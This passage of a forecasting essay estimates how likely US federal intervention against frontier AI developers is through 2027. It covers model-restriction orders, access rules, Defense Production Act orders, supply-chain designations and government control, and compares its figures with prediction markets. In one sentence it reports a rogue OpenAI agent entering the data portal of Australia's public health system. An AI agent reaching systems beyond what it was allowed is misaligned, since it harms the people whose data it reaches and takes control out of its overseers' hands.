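The resemblance is weaker in two other ways. Many of the powers that governments reused quickly restricted foreign companies, which have fewer defenders in Washington than American ones. Governments also tended to reuse a power when they could not easily get what they wanted without it. The Energy Department needed an order to keep a coal plant open, but an AI developer may delay a release because an official asks.

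### Choosing a reference class

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of past cases. The table gives the chance of another use in the roughly 13 months from December 5, 2026, to the end of 2027.

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 powers, after six months without reuse | Waiting-time calculation above | 19% |
| "Is informed" letters to any company | Seven known rounds since the September 2020 letter on SMIC | 70% |
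| DPA priority orders for a new civilian purpose | Three in the 26 years after the California gas order | 12% |
| Orders to a single business at home | Three of four led to an order to another business within a year | 70% at the start |
| Seizures of a working American company under an emergency power | None known since Truman took the steel mills in 1952 | under 1% |

The figure for letters is high because it includes those about chips, factory tools and design software. Only one of the eight known rounds of letters (including the one on SMIC) concerned an AI model. If the same share of future rounds does, the chance of a letter about an AI model is about 14 per cent, close to the figure for the 18 powers.

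The four single-business orders went to General Motors, Gazprom Germania, the Campbell plant and Nexperia. In the first three cases, an order to another company followed within about three months. These cases are therefore a poor guide to a power that officials have not used for six months.

Seizures are the right comparison for a government takeover of an AI company, but not for a restriction on a model. Much of the disagreement about whether the government will "intervene" in AI comes from confusing takeovers with restrictions.

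### Obstacles specific to AI

**Litigation.** A Just Security article on the June executive order argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory licensing system that had no plausible basis in a statute. This is probably right for a system based on the order alone, which invokes no statute, but Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited one. Courts took many months to stop the IEEPA tariffs and the first Campbell order, and a restricted model might be out of date after a similar delay. A developer also has to be willing to sue, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon but not Commerce.

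Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author needed an export licence to publish it, and a district court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend that reasoning to object code, which instructs a machine rather than communicating with people. Weights look more like object code than like an academic paper.

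The case is not binding precedent, and the question is still open. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech safeguards into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts treat weights as speech. The First Amendment would probably protect researchers who publish methods more than a company that sells access to a model on its own servers.

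Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, adds that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An order like the June one therefore works best against companies that keep their weights private, as the leading American developers generally do.

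Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad, which should worry an administration that wants to win the AI race. But investors have given officials little reason to hold back. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, one market's estimate of the company's value at its IPO fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two.

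The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027. It could hold hearings, but the president could veto any new limits. Congress could also make intervention easier. The Center for American Progress mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and wants a clear temporary power to restrict models, with court review. Anthropic took a similar position in its response to the June order, quoted in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

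A senior official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the reported weakness had damaged the government's trust and led to the June order (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If lost trust was the main reason for the order, other developers are less likely to receive one, though the request to OpenAI shows that they can still face pressure.

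None of these obstacles would reliably stop a determined president before 2028, and there are reasons to expect more intervention. Models are getting stronger, and some incidents have already involved autonomous agents. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a rogue OpenAI agent that got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. The review process lets officials see some models before release, which gives them more chances to object. They also learned in June that one letter can take a model offline the same evening.

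### Five events to forecast

Each forecast covers December 6, 2026, to December 31, 2027. An official document, a court filing or a statement by the company must confirm the event by the deadline. Reports that rely only on anonymous sources do not count. An event still counts if it is later defeated in court.

The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading American developers and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models. "Frontier developer" below means any of these six companies or another US company whose models match theirs.

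1. **Another order on a named model.** A federal agency issues a binding order or letter, under any statute, that limits who may use or receive a specific model from a US developer. Voluntary limits do not count.
2. **A published rule on access.** An agency publishes a final or interim final rule that restricts access to frontier models or their weights, or requires approval before release. Proposed rules and unpublished frameworks do not count.
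3. **A compulsory DPA order.** The government uses Title I to make a frontier developer supply or prioritise AI models or computing services. Routine priority ratings that a company accepts with a contract do not count. Neither do reporting requirements under Title VII or orders for chips.
4. **Another supply-chain risk designation.** The government formally uses section 3252 or section 4713 against a US AI developer other than Anthropic. An announcement on social media is not enough.
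5. **Government control.** The federal government gains a majority of a frontier developer's voting shares, or dominant managerial authority over the company or its main models. The second test follows Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*. A minority stake does not count.

### From starting rates to forecasts

The starting rates come from past cases, and the percentage-point adjustments to them are judgements. A change of president needs no adjustment because the next term begins in 2029.

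| | Model order | Access rule | DPA order | Designation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 19 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 1 |
| Fit with past cases | +8 | −5 | −5 | −9 | 0 |
| Stronger models | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Standing review process | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Officials know the tools | +3 | +3 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Litigation and speech | −3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Market effects | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
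| New Congress | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Quarrel with one company | −3 | −1 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| Cooperation instead of orders | −4 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Forecast** | **25%** | **10%** | **5%** | **5%** | **2%** |

Another order on a named model is the most likely of the five outcomes. The steady supply of new models raises its likelihood the most. Cooperation lowers it, because officials have no reason to write a letter when a developer fixes a problem privately.

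The forecast for an access rule starts from the share of powers that led to a general rule within a year. One of the two rules counted in that share came within 60 days, so the chance is lower for the time remaining. The letters about AI chips led to general rules, which is a reason to raise the forecast, but this administration has moved away from general rules on AI models.

The 12 per cent rate for new DPA orders covers every industry, so the chance for AI alone has to be lower, though the Pentagon's February threat raises it. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether an order is legal depends on what the government demands, and that the act's ambiguities help both sides. An order to deliver an existing product sooner would be easier to defend than one to retrain a model without its restrictions. The Pentagon also has an alternative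 to the DPA, and Lawfare observed that in February the Pentagon appeared to drop the DPA threat in favour of the designation.

Designations have gone nine months without a known reuse, so the waiting-time calculation is 1 − (8/9 × 7/8) ≈ 22 per cent. This is slightly higher than the rate for model orders only because one more reuse in the table falls inside the window. The reductions are large because there are few similar targets. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work, so a second designation would probably need another public refusal.

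The starting estimate for government control is below 1 per cent, rounded up here. The Defense Production Act's (DPA) requisition power expired in 1953, and a takeover might fail even if it were legal. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how employees carry in their heads. The government can seize computers and weights, but it cannot use the DPA to make researchers stay.

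A financial rescue is a more plausible route to government control. The government took majority stakes in the insurer AIG and in General Motors during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose public ownership if investors abandon the two companies. A market crash would therefore make government control more likely, but most other interventions more costly.

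If the five events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 40 per cent. They share causes, such as a serious AI incident, so they would tend to happen together, which lowers the chance to perhaps one in three. The forecast for model orders affects this total most and is the least certain. A reader who thinks developers will resist more often could reasonably put it at 40 per cent.

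### Why a count of orders can mislead

A credible threat can reduce the number of formal orders while increasing the government's influence. Suppose officials make ten requests a year. At first, developers accept six and refuse four, and officials issue orders after two of the refusals. The government gets its way eight times. Once developers have seen what an order can do, they accept nine requests, and officials issue an order after the only refusal. The government now gets its way all ten times, although a count of orders would show intervention falling by half.

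The numbers are invented, but events since June fit the mechanism. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce took Anthropic's models offline. The Center for American Progress calls the June order an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". In July, officials went further and began dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to two people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of a CNBC report. Developers had previously made those choices. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

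Anthropic refused to give in to the February ultimatum, and the Pentagon then used two formal powers against it. The law firm Jones Walker describes the episode as regulation by a 72-hour ultimatum followed by a blacklist. A threat reduces the number of formal orders only if the company gives in, which depends on what officials demand. A company gives up less by delaying a release for two weeks than by dropping a principle it has defended in public.

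Anyone tracking intervention should therefore keep a separate count of releases that developers delayed, limited or changed at the government's request. The count would be incomplete because companies don't have to disclose these requests, but it would probably rise through 2027 even if there were still no formal orders.

### Published forecasts and prediction markets

Other forecasters have asked related questions, usually with different deadlines. The closest match on licensing, *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) on the forecasting site Metaculus, closes on the same date as the five forecasts. Metaculus also has a question on mandatory safety checks. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* and Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* are on similar topics.

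Two Manifold questions concern the DPA: *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* and *Will the Defense Production Act be invoked in 2026?*. Three others concern government control of AI companies: Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, and a Kalshi market that Octagon AI summarises. Manifold uses play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket take real-money bets.

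| Question | Source | Date of forecast | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal US veto power over the deployment of frontier AI | Metaculus | August 2025 | before 2028 | 10% |
| Federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models | Metaculus | October 2025 | before January 20, 2029 | 25% |
| Law or executive order with a new AI safety requirement for private companies | Manifold | May 2026 | end of 2026 | 26% |
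| Federal law with at least one listed AI restriction | Polymarket | May 2026 | end of 2026 | 28% |
| DPA "used to compel Anthropic" | Manifold | March 2026 | July 1, 2026 | 13% |
| Any formal invocation of the DPA | Manifold | April 2026 | end of 2026 | 23% |
| US government control of any US AI company or project | Metaculus | autumn 2025 | before 2029 | 20% |
| US government "ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory | Manifold | September 2025 | before 2029 | 23% |
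| US government "operational control of any private AI company or project" | Octagon AI | June 2026 | before 2030 | 40% |

Some of these prices deserve little weight. The market on any use of the DPA was at 23 per cent in April 2026, though Trump issued several determinations under the act that month that seem to meet the market's terms. The Kalshi price came from only 419 contracts. It fell nine points on April 16 and rose nine on April 18, for no known reason.

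The veto question is more useful because it had 72 forecasters and their forecasts were close together. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10 per cent chance from August 2025 to the end of 2027 implies about 5 per cent for the last 13 months. The 10 per cent forecast for an access rule is higher because a rule could restrict access without giving the government a veto, and because the Metaculus figure predates the events of 2026.

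The largest disagreement is over control. On the same assumption, the three questions in the table imply a 7 to 14 per cent chance over the 13 months, compared with the 2 per cent forecast above. Wording explains part of the gap. Two of the questions cover any AI company or even a single project, so taking over one small contractor's project could count.

A forecasting workshop gave lower probabilities for the more drastic forms of intervention. IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development* asked experts and forecasters who would build the first system at an advanced level the workshop called AIR-10, assuming that it first appears in the United States by 2035. They put the chance of a government-led project at 34 per cent, with consortia and contractors accounting for most of that. They gave only 4 per cent to a nationalised company and 3 per cent to legal compulsion of a private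 company.

People can also mistake ownership for control. In early July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government a 5 per cent stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no talks with the White House about a stake. Prediction markets in early June put the chance of a government stake in OpenAI at 64 per cent, according to Octagon AI. Under the rules in Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in?*, any direct equity would count, so a 5 per cent holding would qualify even if it gave the government no say over OpenAI's models.
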